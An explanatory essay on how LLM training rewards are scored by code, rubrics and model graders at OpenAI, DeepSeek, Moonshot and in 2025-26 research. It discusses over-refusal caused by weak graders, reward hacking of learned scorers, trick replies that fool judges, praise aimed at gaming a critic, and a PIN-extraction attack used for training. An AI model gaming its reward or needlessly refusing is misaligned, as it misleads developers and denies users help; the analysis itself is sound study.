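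Code could not easily determine whether a response was judgemental, illogical or contained disallowed content, or whether a request deserved a refusal. For training, the team used automatic labels to assign each prompt to a response type. These labels agreed with human ones on 85 per cent of the prompts marked for compliance and 90 per cent of those marked for hard refusal. Even a checker that detected apologies perfectly would reward the wrong behaviour if the prompt was mislabelled.

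OpenAI had used a model for exact tests before. One rubric in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) required a refusal in the desired style to include an apology starting with "I" and forbade the word "we". A program can check for "we" without error, but OpenAI had GPT-4 judge the whole rubric. Grading a whole rubric in one model call is convenient, which may be reason enough to do it when the model is accurate.

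### The experiments

The method's human-labelled data consisted of 518 completions. For each one, researchers marked every proposition true or false, then used these labels to tune the grader's prompts. They compared three policies of roughly GPT-4's size. The first was trained on helpfulness data alone. The second was also trained on human safety data, for which experienced annotators rated four replies to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. The third had some supervised training on the ideal replies written to fit the weights, and was then trained with rule-based rewards.

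For the human evaluation, researchers on the team graded the replies without knowing which model had written them. They labelled 283 of the prompts as calling for compliance and 70 as calling for a hard refusal.

| Training | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

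F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it weights unsafe replies and needless refusals about equally. Rule-based rewards have the highest F1. A developer who thinks one set of bomb instructions is worse than a dozen needless refusals could reasonably prefer the model trained on human safety data, which produced no unsafe replies.

The helpful-only model looks safer in this table than it is, probably because most of the prompts were harmless. The team also tested the models on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On those prompts, the grader found no disallowed content in 69 per cent of the helpful-only model's replies, compared with 96 per cent for the model trained with rule-based rewards and 99.8 per cent for the model trained with human safety data.

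The human-data model over-refused because of a gap in its training data. The team's first attempt at this baseline refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Only a third of the annotators' data for harmless prompts included a badly rated refusal, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as real answers. The team added refusals from a list of about 50 and trained again, and the table shows this repaired version. A rule-based reward avoids the problem because it penalises a needless refusal whenever the policy produces one, even if no annotator included an example. The baseline used only one dataset, though, and better-balanced human data might have come closer to the rule-based reward's results.

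Rule scores could also correct an over-cautious reward model. When the team added them to the reward model trained on human safety data, the share of harmless prompts that a medium-sized policy answered rose from 75 to 92 per cent, while the share of replies that were not unsafe fell from 99 to 96 per cent. (The paper's appendix appears to have the headings of these two columns the wrong way round. As printed, they would make the helpful-only model one of the safest, which contradicts the text.)

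### How much depended on the grader

The grader's accuracy, averaged over the propositions, rose steeply with its size:

| Grader | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% |
| Small | 68.1% |
| Medium | 74.8% |
| Large | 93.6% |

The smallest grader was right less than half the time. The team measured accuracy on the same 518 completions they had used to tune the prompts, so even the best grader's score may be slightly too high. That grader's accuracy also varied, from 99.6 per cent for threatening language to 82.9 per cent for whether a reply fully complies with the request.

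A weak grader mostly made the policy refuse too often, without making it much less safe, so measuring only unsafe content would have missed most of the damage. With the smallest grader, the total reward ranked a worse reply above the ideal one in 33 per cent of comparisons on prompts that called for compliance, but in only 5 per cent on prompts that called for a hard refusal. A short refusal is easier to recognise than a complete and accurate answer, so refusing was the most reliable way for the policy to earn reward from a poor grader.

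The team also trained a medium-sized policy with only the rule score on safety prompts, leaving out the helpfulness reward model. The share of replies that were not unsafe barely changed, from 94.5 per cent with both signals to 94.1. The share of harmless prompts answered fell from 93.7 to 91.3 per cent, which could be noise given standard errors of about one point. The written rules therefore seem to have supplied nearly all the optimisation pressure that affected refusals on these prompts. This doesn't show that the reward model is dispensable, because a reply that attempts a harmless request and does it badly still counts as "not over-refusing". Without the reward model, the policy's main incentive to answer well is the full-compliance proposition, which the grader judged least accurately.

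### Shared scorers and fixed weights

Some of the evidence for the method comes from the scorer used to train the model. The automatic evaluations used new prompts and ignored the weights, but they relied on the same propositions, so the model may have learned to match the grader's mistakes as well as its correct judgements. The WildChat test gives a rough idea of how much this matters, because the team scored the replies in three ways. Rule-based rewards improved on helpful-only training by 27 percentage points when scored with the training propositions, by 22 points with OpenAI's moderation model, which had also helped to select the prompts, and by 10 points with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. Llama Guard 2 follows a different safety policy, so the smaller gain may partly reflect a different definition of unsafe content. All three measures and the human evaluation show an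 improvement, but its size is much less certain.

The weights are another weak point because they stay fixed while the policy changes, and the hinge loss ensures the right order only among the replies used for fitting. In the password example, the malicious code loses because the reward model scores it 1.5. If the policy found a more thorough and better presented version that scored 5, its total would be 2.0 and it would beat the polite refusal. Any weighted sum allows this kind of trade unless the penalty is larger than the most the other terms can add.

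An experiment with hand-set weights shows a similar effect on a norm of style. The team gave the ideal class a weight of 1, the acceptable class a third and the disallowed class −1. The medium-sized policy seldom produced disallowed content, but it used the ideal style in only 3 per cent of the cases that called for a hard refusal. An ideal refusal earned only two-thirds of a point more than an acceptable one, and differences in wording probably changed the reward model's score by more than that. Multiplying all the weights by ten raised the share of hard refusals in the ideal style to 68 per cent, though the policy also refused slightly more harmless requests. With the fitted weights, the share was 77 per cent.

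These experiments did not test the grader very hard. In the main runs, the policy trained on each safety prompt only once, so the results give little evidence about whether longer training would have exposed weaknesses in the grader. Mu and colleagues also limit their claims to behaviour that can be separated into explicit, easily judged propositions, and they doubt that essay quality can be broken down this way.

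### Use in OpenAI's models and later methods

According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used the approach since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to use it in later models. OpenAI also warned that moving safety checks from people to AI can reduce human oversight and amplify a grader's biases. In the simpler version described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-4 picked one option from a multiple-choice rubric, such as "a refusal in the desired style" or "containing disallowed content", and OpenAI set the weights to overcome the reward model's undesired preferences. GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for disallowed content, but several other safety measures contributed to that figure.

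Under rule-based rewards, the model never reads the rules and has to infer them from its scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the text of the safety policy. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data. It then places the relevant policy in the model's prompt and collects answers whose reasoning refers to it. A reward model with access to the policy filters these examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided. Reinforcement learning follows, with the same learned reward model scoring the answers. OpenAI used the method for its o-series and reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. However, o1 also reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4o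 does not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policy text.

For GPT-5, OpenAI kept this approach but changed the reward. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiply a helpfulness score h by a safety score s, both between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

An answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is, so the trade in the password example can't occur. A refusal that offers a useful alternative can still score well for helpfulness. But if the safety scorer wrongly gives a dangerous answer 0.9, the answer keeps nine-tenths of its helpfulness score. In a controlled comparison with a model given refusal training, human reviewers rated 90 per cent of the new model's replies safe, against 87 per cent of the other model's. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53 per cent of pairs and the other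 model's more helpful in 30 per cent. The two models differed in their whole approach to safety training, so the gain is not evidence for multiplication in particular.

OpenAI has also trained a model to follow a written policy using only code to grade its responses. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the Model Spec's ranking of instructions by source. They considered language-model judges prone to reward hacking, so they scored every task with a Python checker and excluded tasks, such as jailbreaks, that Python could not grade objectively. In a typical task, a high-ranking message forbids the model to reveal a PIN, and an attacking model writes a user message to extract it. The designers decided in advance which instruction takes priority, so the checker only has to search for the PIN.

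The training carried over to norms that no checker had scored. When the researchers put a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent, as measured by a language model. A model could also keep a PIN secret by refusing every request, so the training set included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. Without these requests, the average score on over-refusal tests, where higher is better, fell from 0.95 to 0.83. Even with them, the trained model's win rate against o1 in ordinary chat fell from 71 to 66 per cent, and its score on a measure of the style users prefer fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

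## DeepSeek's division by type of task

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, divided its rewards by type of task. Code checked answers to maths problems and programming exercises, while a reward model scored responses to requests for essays or advice. OpenAI's rule-based rewards instead divide a behavioural standard by norm, so a single refusal gets separate scores for its apology, tone and content.

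Dividing by type of task is simple to run, since nobody has to break a standard into propositions, but it assigns some norms to the wrong scorer. The tenant's question about the deposit would count as a general request, so a reward model would score the reply, including the 60-word limit, which code could check exactly. If a pupil asked for help with an equation, code would check the answer, but nothing would score whether the explanation was patient or readable.

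### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, using code to score answers wherever rules could validate them. For maths problems, the model had to put its final answer in a box, where a program could find it. For programming exercises, a compiler ran the model's solution against test cases. When a question had a known answer that could be worded in many ways, a reward model judged whether the response matched it. The reward model also scored creative writing, based only on the request and the response.

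DeepSeek preferred to check answers with code because it considered rule-based validation resistant to manipulation. It also tried to make the reward model harder to manipulate by including the reasoning behind each judgement in the training data. For open-ended questions, V3 also judged its own answers, and DeepSeek took a vote over several judgements. On RewardBench, which tests how often a judge picks the better of two responses, voting over six judgements raised V3's average from 87.0 to 89.6 per cent, so it still chose the worse response about one time in ten.

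### R1-Zero: accuracy and format alone

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it had trained with code as the only scorer. The researchers started from V3's base model, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, and used GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on R1-Zero and its successor R1, gives the reward as

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{rule}} = \text{Reward}_{\text{acc}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{format}}$$

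with equal weights. The accuracy reward depended only on the final answer or program. In maths, it was 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not. The format reward checked that the model had put its reasoning between a pair of tags. Nothing scored the reasoning inside the tags, because the researchers suspected that imposing human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

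DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for these tasks because its researchers had observed that such models were prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. The scale of the training helps explain the concern about reward hacking. Each step used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, so over the full run the policy had more than five million chances to come across a false positive. The penalty for drifting from the reference model did little to constrain the policy, since its coefficient was only 0.001 and the researchers replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps.

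DeepSeek had also tried *process reward models*, which score individual steps of reasoning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study that reconstructs how research projects developed, lists DeepSeek's reasons for giving up on them: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also wrote that using a model to score the steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

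R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which was also hard to read. The mixing wasn't reward hacking, since a correct answer earned the same reward whatever language the reasoning was in. The model also followed instructions poorly. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that code can check, it met every requirement in only 46.6 per cent of prompts. Code could have scored these norms, but the division by task had left them out of the reward.

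### The stages of R1

DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages, two of which used examples instead of rewards. It began by fine-tuning V3's base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. To make these examples, annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results.

The next stage was reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with R1-Zero's two rewards and a new one for *language consistency*:

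$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{Num}(\text{Words}_{\text{target}})}{\text{Num}(\text{Words})}$$

The reward was the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. If the target was English and 180 of 200 words were in English, the reward was 0.9. Like the shop's count of Greek letters, this is a mechanical test, and reasoning can pass it and still be unreadable.

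DeepSeek added the language score directly to the other rewards, which gives it more influence under GRPO than its size suggests. Suppose all four rollouts for a problem are correct and well formatted, but one has a language score of 0.8 and the others score 1. The advantages are −1.73 for the mixed-language rollout and 0.58 for each of the others, the same as if it were the only wrong answer. On easy problems, training can therefore penalize a few words in the wrong language as strongly as a wrong answer.

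DeepSeek tested the language reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model mixed languages more and more during training without the reward, but its language consistency stayed stable with it. The reward left maths performance about the same and made coding performance slightly worse. The researchers accepted this loss because people prefer readable reasoning. A test on one small model is weak evidence of how the reward affected R1's performance, because R1 has 671 billion parameters. R1's training questions were all in Chinese or English, and the finished model could still answer in English when a user wrote in another language.

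In the third stage, the researchers sampled many responses from the improved model and kept about 600,000 correct ones. They now used a learned scorer for reasoning tasks too, with V3 comparing some answers with the reference where rules could not. They also discarded reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. They then fine-tuned the base model on the remaining responses and about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. A learned scorer is probably safer as a filter than as a reward, because the policy doesn't get thousands of updates in which to learn to exploit the scorer's errors.

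The last stage was reinforcement learning on reasoning and general prompts together. DeepSeek gives the reward for a mixed batch as

$$\text{Reward} = \text{Reward}_{\text{reasoning}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{general}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{language}}$$

where the reasoning part is the accuracy and format reward from R1-Zero, and

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{general}} = \text{Reward}_{\text{reward model}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{format}}$$

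| Reward | Prompts | Scorer | Part of the response scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Maths, code, science, logic | Code | Final answer or program |
| Format | All | Code | Tags around the reasoning |
| Language consistency | All | Code | Reasoning |
| Helpfulness | General | Reward model | Final summary |
| Harmlessness | Safety | Reward model | Reasoning and summary |

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. V3 judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset so that the model would not learn to favour long ones. It excluded the policy's reasoning from the helpfulness score to avoid interfering with that reasoning. DeepSeek trained the harmlessness model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe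 or unsafe. This model scored the reasoning too, since harmful content can appear there.

Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness or the safety dataset, and answers to it received only that dataset's score. This avoids weighing the two scores against each other. However, a dangerous answer to a prompt in the helpfulness dataset lost reward only if the helpfulness model gave it a low score, whereas OpenAI multiplied the helpfulness and safety scores of every answer.

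### Four hundred steps of preference rewards

The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the final 400. The researchers found that training longer with preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. They show a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

The curve shows that the reward had become a poor guide to the model's overall quality. Whether the policy was exploiting errors in the helpfulness model is less clear, because that model did not score contest programs and training on one kind of task can worsen performance on another without any gaming. To distinguish these explanations, people would have to judge whether the highly rated summaries were really more helpful.

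Later models have far surpassed R1's results from January 2025, but the differences between stages are still informative. In the table, Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 are the versions of R1 after each of the first three stages. ArenaHard uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare responses to open-ended prompts.

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IFEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Code rewards only | 77.9% | 1444 | 46.6% | 53.6 |
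| Dev1 | Readable examples | 59.0% | 1534 | 71.7% | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 1687 | 72.0% | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 1746 | 78.1% | 75.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on all tasks | 79.8% | 2029 | 83.3% | 92.3 |

Between Dev1 and Dev2, programmatic rewards raised the AIME score by 15 points, barely changed instruction-following and coincided with a small drop on ArenaHard. Optimising for reasoning did little for unscored norms. ArenaHard then rose by almost 17 points in the last stage, probably mostly because of the 400 steps with preference rewards. Some of that gain may be specific to ArenaHard, because V3 had labelled the helpfulness model's training pairs using ArenaHard-style judging prompts. The Codeforces rating rose by 283 points in the same stage, so coding did not suffer overall.

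### Do rules resist manipulation?

DeepSeek's statement about rule-based validation is most convincing for problems with one short answer. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a policy can hardly pass the check without finding the right one. R1-Zero's accuracy rose substantially over prolonged training against its checker.

The case is weaker for the rest of the reasoning data. The science questions were multiple-choice with four to eight options, so a random guess would earn full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. A maths checker can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, and a wrong program can pass an incomplete set of tests. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to determine. Its checkers looked robust partly because it had chosen tasks whose answers are hard to fake.

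The evidence that learned scorers are worse is also indirect. DeepSeek's curve comes from a reward model for helpfulness, so it can't separate the weakness of learned scorers from the difficulty of scoring helpfulness by any method. A fair test would use both code and a reward model to score answers to the same maths problems. *DeepSeek-R1* is more careful in its conclusion than the remark about V3. It says that a model-based reward becomes easier to exploit as training progresses, and that the researchers had no reliable reward for tasks such as writing. For those tasks they relied on supervised examples and only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

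### Kimi K2's critic

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, tried to use checkable tasks to improve the scorer for other tasks. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes using code to score maths, logic puzzles and programs, much as DeepSeek did. But for complex instructions, Moonshot divided the work by norm. Code checked requirements such as length, a language model judged those that needed interpretation, and a further check screened for responses that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction.

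For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 acted as its own *critic*, comparing pairs of its responses against rubrics. Some rubrics describe general qualities such as clarity. Others prevent gaming of the critic by forbidding praise for the user at the start of a response and explanations of why the response is good.

During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the critic with the policy's latest responses to prompts with checkable answers. If the critic scores a fluent but wrong solution above a clumsy correct one, the checker exposes the mistake and the update can correct the critic's scoring. A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, whereas this critic keeps training on the policy's current errors.

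The benefit may not extend to tasks that have no checkable answer. Moonshot says that it does, but its account of the method gives no comparison with a critic that did not receive the updates. Practice at spotting wrong solutions may do little to help a critic recognise tactless advice. Moonshot also acknowledges that its rubrics can favour confident answers to uncertain questions, because they penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong". Practice on maths problems is unlikely to correct this bias, since hedging does not affect whether a solution is correct.

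Moonshot has since released larger models, including *Kimi K3* (2026), so K2's critic may not reflect its current practice.

### Open-weight developers in 2026

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it has replaced reward models that return only a number with a generative reward model that uses rubrics. As with Kimi K2, the policy does the judging, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek describes the scoring as highly robust and says that it needs few human annotations, but does not compare it with the older reward models. A policy that doesn't recognise a fault in its own answer may also miss it when judging.

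The division by task now extends to the models themselves. DeepSeek trains a separate specialist for each domain, with its own prompts and rewards, and then merges more than ten of these into one model by *on-policy distillation*. The student model writes responses, and training brings its probabilities for each token closer to those of the specialists. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

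where π_θ is the student, π_{E_i} is specialist i, w_i is its weight, and D_KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. This replaced the stage in which earlier models trained on mixed rewards. A reward for good writing can no longer pull directly on the coding specialist while it trains, which is the kind of conflict that R1's Codeforces curve suggests. But if a specialist has learned to exploit its scorer, the student can copy the habit.

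Other developers have adopted the same arrangement. Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training five specialist models separately, for areas such as software engineering and web search, and then combining them through distillation.

Developers have also begun to use learned scorers for reasoning tasks that R1 avoided. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how Nvidia's Nemotron model learned to write olympiad proofs by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems. The reward largely follows DeepSeekMath-V2, in which a trained model grades the proofs. The training reward rose quickly, as did scores on 133 separate problems graded by GPT-5.5. The second result shows that the policy was not just learning to raise its score from the training grader, although two language models may overlook the same gap in a proof.

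## Sending each requirement to code or to a model

A single request often needs both code and a learned scorer. For example, a building manager might ask a chatbot for a notice that the lift will be closed on 14 May. The notice must have at most 40 words, include the phrase "Riverside House", sound warm, and say that the front desk will help anyone who can't manage the stairs.

The model writes two versions. The warm one has 43 words, three too many: "Dear neighbours, the lift at Riverside House will be closed on 14 May. We're sorry for the trouble. If the stairs are difficult for you, please call at the front desk, where someone will gladly help with your shopping, post or anything else." The curt one has 17: "Riverside House: lift closed 14 May. Use the stairs. If you can't, the front desk will help."

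Several systems from 2025 and 2026 would split this request into its four requirements, send each one to code or to a model, and merge the scores into a single reward.

### Finding the requirements

A language model can list a request's requirements directly, but Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, got better lists by having models attempt the request first. Four small models write replies of varying quality. A larger model reads the replies and turns each possible failure into a yes/no question, such as "Does the notice sound warm?", with a weight from 0 to 100 for its importance. When the researchers compared checklists for 50 instructions by hand, they preferred the one based on attempts 56 per cent of the time and the direct list 38 per cent. The main advantage of using attempts was that each question more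 often tested a single thing.

In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe constraints that an existing reply already met, then added them to the original prompt. This avoids combinations of constraints that no reply could satisfy. They used Python scripts to write the length limits, because language models are bad at judging length. Their training set has 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. In *RECAST*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) also started from existing replies, but used nine small programs to measure properties such as word count. Each constraint based on these measurements comes with a matching check, so no model has to write one.

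Weng and colleagues work from the prompt alone, before training starts. One model writes a weighted rubric, while another extracts the constraints that code can check and compiles them into Python. Neither model receives the other's output, so a mistake in the rubric can't spread to the checkers. However, the 40-word limit may appear in both the rubric and the checkers.

### Choosing a scorer

Peng and colleagues call a constraint "hard" if simple rules about words can settle it and "soft" if checking it requires understanding meaning. (Anthropic's "hard constraints" for Claude are unrelated.) A language model sorts the constraints. It would send the notice's length and phrase to code and its tone and content to a judge. It would also write a one-line word count in Python to check the length.

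Viswanathan and colleagues set a much stricter condition for using code. They prompt their sorter to write a program only when it is completely sure that the program will check the requirement exactly, and to leave everything else to a human expert described as reliable and cheap. They also tell it that deferring to the expert is the safest choice 95 per cent of the time. The expert is fictional, and a language-model judge scores the deferred items.

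Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Huawei took a third approach in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, where they trained a model to answer questions about images. In their system, RLR3, each criterion can have a tag naming one of six functions, which compare text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, boxes or points. If the tag names the time function, a language model finds the time in the reply and the function compares it with the right answer. Criteria without a tag go to a judge, which scores them 0, 0.5 or 1.

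A tagged criterion still depends on a model to read the reply. The designers therefore forbid tags where the extracted "value" would be the model's own yes or no, as in the credit agent's rule about restructuring advice. They also hide the right answer from the extracting model so that it can't copy the answer, and hide the image from both models so that neither can solve the problem for the policy.

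The share of requirements that went to code varied widely. In VerIF's training set, 22.3 per cent of constraints were hard, counting only length and keywords. The paper lists format as hard in its method description but counts it as soft here, because code can't easily verify a requirement such as a hierarchical layout. Weng and colleagues took about 5,000 prompts from the same set and found 1.78 checkable constraints per prompt, which would be about 29 per cent if those prompts had the usual 6.2 constraints. Their sorter also accepted paragraph counts and required opening words as checkable. In the data for training RLR3's scorer, 61.1 per cent of 58,224 criteria had tags, probably because questions about charts and geometry tend to have definite answers. Viswanathan and colleagues give no figure for their checklists.

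### How often each scorer is right

Peng and colleagues gave the scorers pairs of replies to the same instruction and had them pick the reply that followed it better. Their benchmark, IFBench, is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name by Pyatkin and colleagues. In some pairs the worse reply broke only hard constraints, and in others only soft ones. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, and Qwen2.5-72B is a larger model that answers directly.

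| Scorer | Hard constraints broken | Soft constraints broken | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Many of these figures are worse than chance, presumably because giving both replies the same verdict counts as an error. Code was about twice as accurate as QwQ when the fault was in a hard constraint, but nearly useless when it was in a soft one. The judge did worst on keywords and length, which the researchers attribute to language models' trouble with counting.

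Weng and colleagues measured how much adding checkers stabilised a reward that otherwise came from a language model. They chose 100 prompts, kept 16 replies to each, and scored each group of replies ten times. The top-ranked reply met all the checkable constraints 48 per cent of the time without checkers and 69.5 per cent with them. Some of that gain was guaranteed, because the same checkers were used both to score the replies and to test them. A less circular measure is how often rescoring moved a reply from one side of its group's average to the other, which would reverse the direction of its update. Adding the checkers cut the rate of these switches from 18.6 to 11.8 per cent.

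The RLR3 audit shows that average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most in training. On ordinary replies, the scorer was right about 95.0 per cent of criteria with the functions and 95.3 per cent without them. The researchers then created 1,000 bad replies, some with no final answer and others designed to trick the scorer. The functions reduced false positives from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent on the replies without an answer, and from 21.2 to 18.0 per cent on the deceptive ones. One question was which part of a power station uses coal and water to make steam. The reply described a "main heat exchange vessel" at length but never named the boiler. The judge gave it full credit, whereas the extracting model found no answer to pass to the function, which returned 0.

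The remaining error rates are high for a reward that a policy will optimise against. On the trick replies, false positives were more common for tagged criteria (21.4 per cent) than for those sent to the judge (13.7 per cent). The two groups contain different criteria, so this doesn't show that judging is safer. But an exact comparison gives little protection when a reply can mislead the model into extracting the wrong value.

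### Merging the scores

VerIF gives one mark for the hard constraints and one for the soft ones:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{Code}(y, C_h) + \text{LLM}(y, C_s)\big)$$

Here y is the reply, and C_h and C_s are the hard and soft constraints. Each mark is 1 only if the reply meets every constraint of that type, so both notices score 0.5. A curt notice that also left out the front desk would score 0.5 too, so the policy gets no extra reward for fixing only one of the two soft faults. RECAST instead averages over all the constraints, which gives both notices 0.75 and rewards each fix separately.

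In the checklist method, code never has the last word. The judge scores every item from 0 to 100, and the method averages 25 samples of its score to reduce noise. If an item also has a program, its verdict counts as 0 or 100 and the method averages it with the judge's score:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad s_i = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}(j_i + p_i) & \text{if item } i \text{ has a program} \\ j_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

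where w_i is the item's weight, j_i the judge's average and p_i the program's verdict. Suppose the checklist for the notice has five equally weighted items and the judge miscounts, giving the warm notice 80 for length. The program gives 0, so the item scores 40. If the warm notice averages 95 on the other four items, its total is 84, which beats a curt notice on 80. Had the program alone scored the length, the warm notice would have had 76 and lost. Merging the two verdicts on length thus makes the training prefer a notice that breaks the limit.

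Weng and colleagues keep the program's verdict intact but put it alongside two scores from a model:

$$R = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha} & \text{if the prompt has checkers} \\[2ex] \dfrac{s_r + \alpha s_g}{1 + \alpha} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rubric score s_r is a weighted average of verdicts of yes (1), part (0.5) or no (0). The code score s_c is the share of checkers that the reply passes, and s_g is an overall mark for quality. All three run from 0 to 1. During training, α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 steps, because the overall mark is most useful early, when replies still differ greatly in quality. This also raises the weight of the code score from a third of the reward to a half, even if the prompt has only one checkable constraint.

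The team also stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, and multiplied the difference from the mean by 6 instead. With the earlier rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70, this lowers the best rollout's advantage from 1.73 to 0.045. In a side experiment, the reward rose faster with this change.

RLR3 adds a *gate*, a rule that lets one score count only if the reply has satisfied another. The rubric marks each criterion as essential or additional, and the reward is

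$$R = m_{\text{content}} \cdot m_{\text{format}} \cdot \sum_k w_k \tilde{s}_k$$

where s̃_k is the adjusted score on criterion k. The content gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. The format gate is 0 for faults such as endless repetition or mixed languages. Good marks on additional criteria therefore can't make up for an essential failure, which the other formulas all allow.

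The adjustment spreads out scores that are close together. If three transcriptions match the correct text by 91, 95 and 99 per cent, all above the pass mark, their adjusted scores are 0.5, 0.75 and 1, where 1 counts as fully correct.

The table shows the result of applying each rule to the two notices. The results for Weng and colleagues' rule are based on assumed scores of 1 from the rubric and 0.9 overall for the warm notice, and 0.6 and 0.7 for the curt one. The results for RLR3 are based on an assumed setup with equal weights that add up to 1, an extra function that counts words, and a rubric in which only warmth is additional.

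| Rule | Warm notice, too long | Curt notice, within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| VerIF | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RECAST | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Checklist | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Weng and colleagues, first step | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Weng and colleagues, after 800 steps | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| RLR3 | 0 | 0.75 |

If the rubric had marked warmth as essential, RLR3 would have given both notices 0. The manager's view of which fault is worse matters more here than the accuracy of any scorer, and the language model that writes the rubric in RLR3 has to guess that view.

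### Whether the division helped training

Peng and colleagues made the most direct comparison by training an open model, Tülu 3 SFT, with GRPO and changing only the scoring. Multi-IF extends IFEval's checkable instructions to several turns and languages, and CFBench covers a wide range of constraints.

| Scoring during training | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
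| Code, hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| QwQ-32B, soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| QwQ-32B, all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |

Code alone was the weakest option, and on CFBench it left the model worse than before training. This is unsurprising, since it left more than three-quarters of the constraints unscored. The combination was best on two of the three benchmarks, but on CFBench it scored a point lower than the run that ignored hard constraints. That result contradicts the paper's claim that removing either scorer made the model worse. The team used IFEval to decide when to stop training, so the IFEval scores may be slightly too high.

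Using the judge for every constraint lowered the IFEval score by a surprisingly small 2.8 points, even though it had picked the right reply in fewer than a third of the hard pairs. This may be because random errors, unlike systematic ones, partly cancel out over thousands of rollouts. The reward also grew faster with the judge alone than with code alone, and the researchers suspected that the judge might be easier to exploit. Replacing QwQ with Qwen2.5-72B in the combined system lowered the score by 7.6 points, so the choice of judge mattered more than adding code.

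A good judge takes a lot of compute, however. QwQ ran on eight GPUs and took up about 80 per cent of each training step. A much smaller judge, trained on 130,000 of QwQ's judgements, needed one GPU, and the policy trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval.

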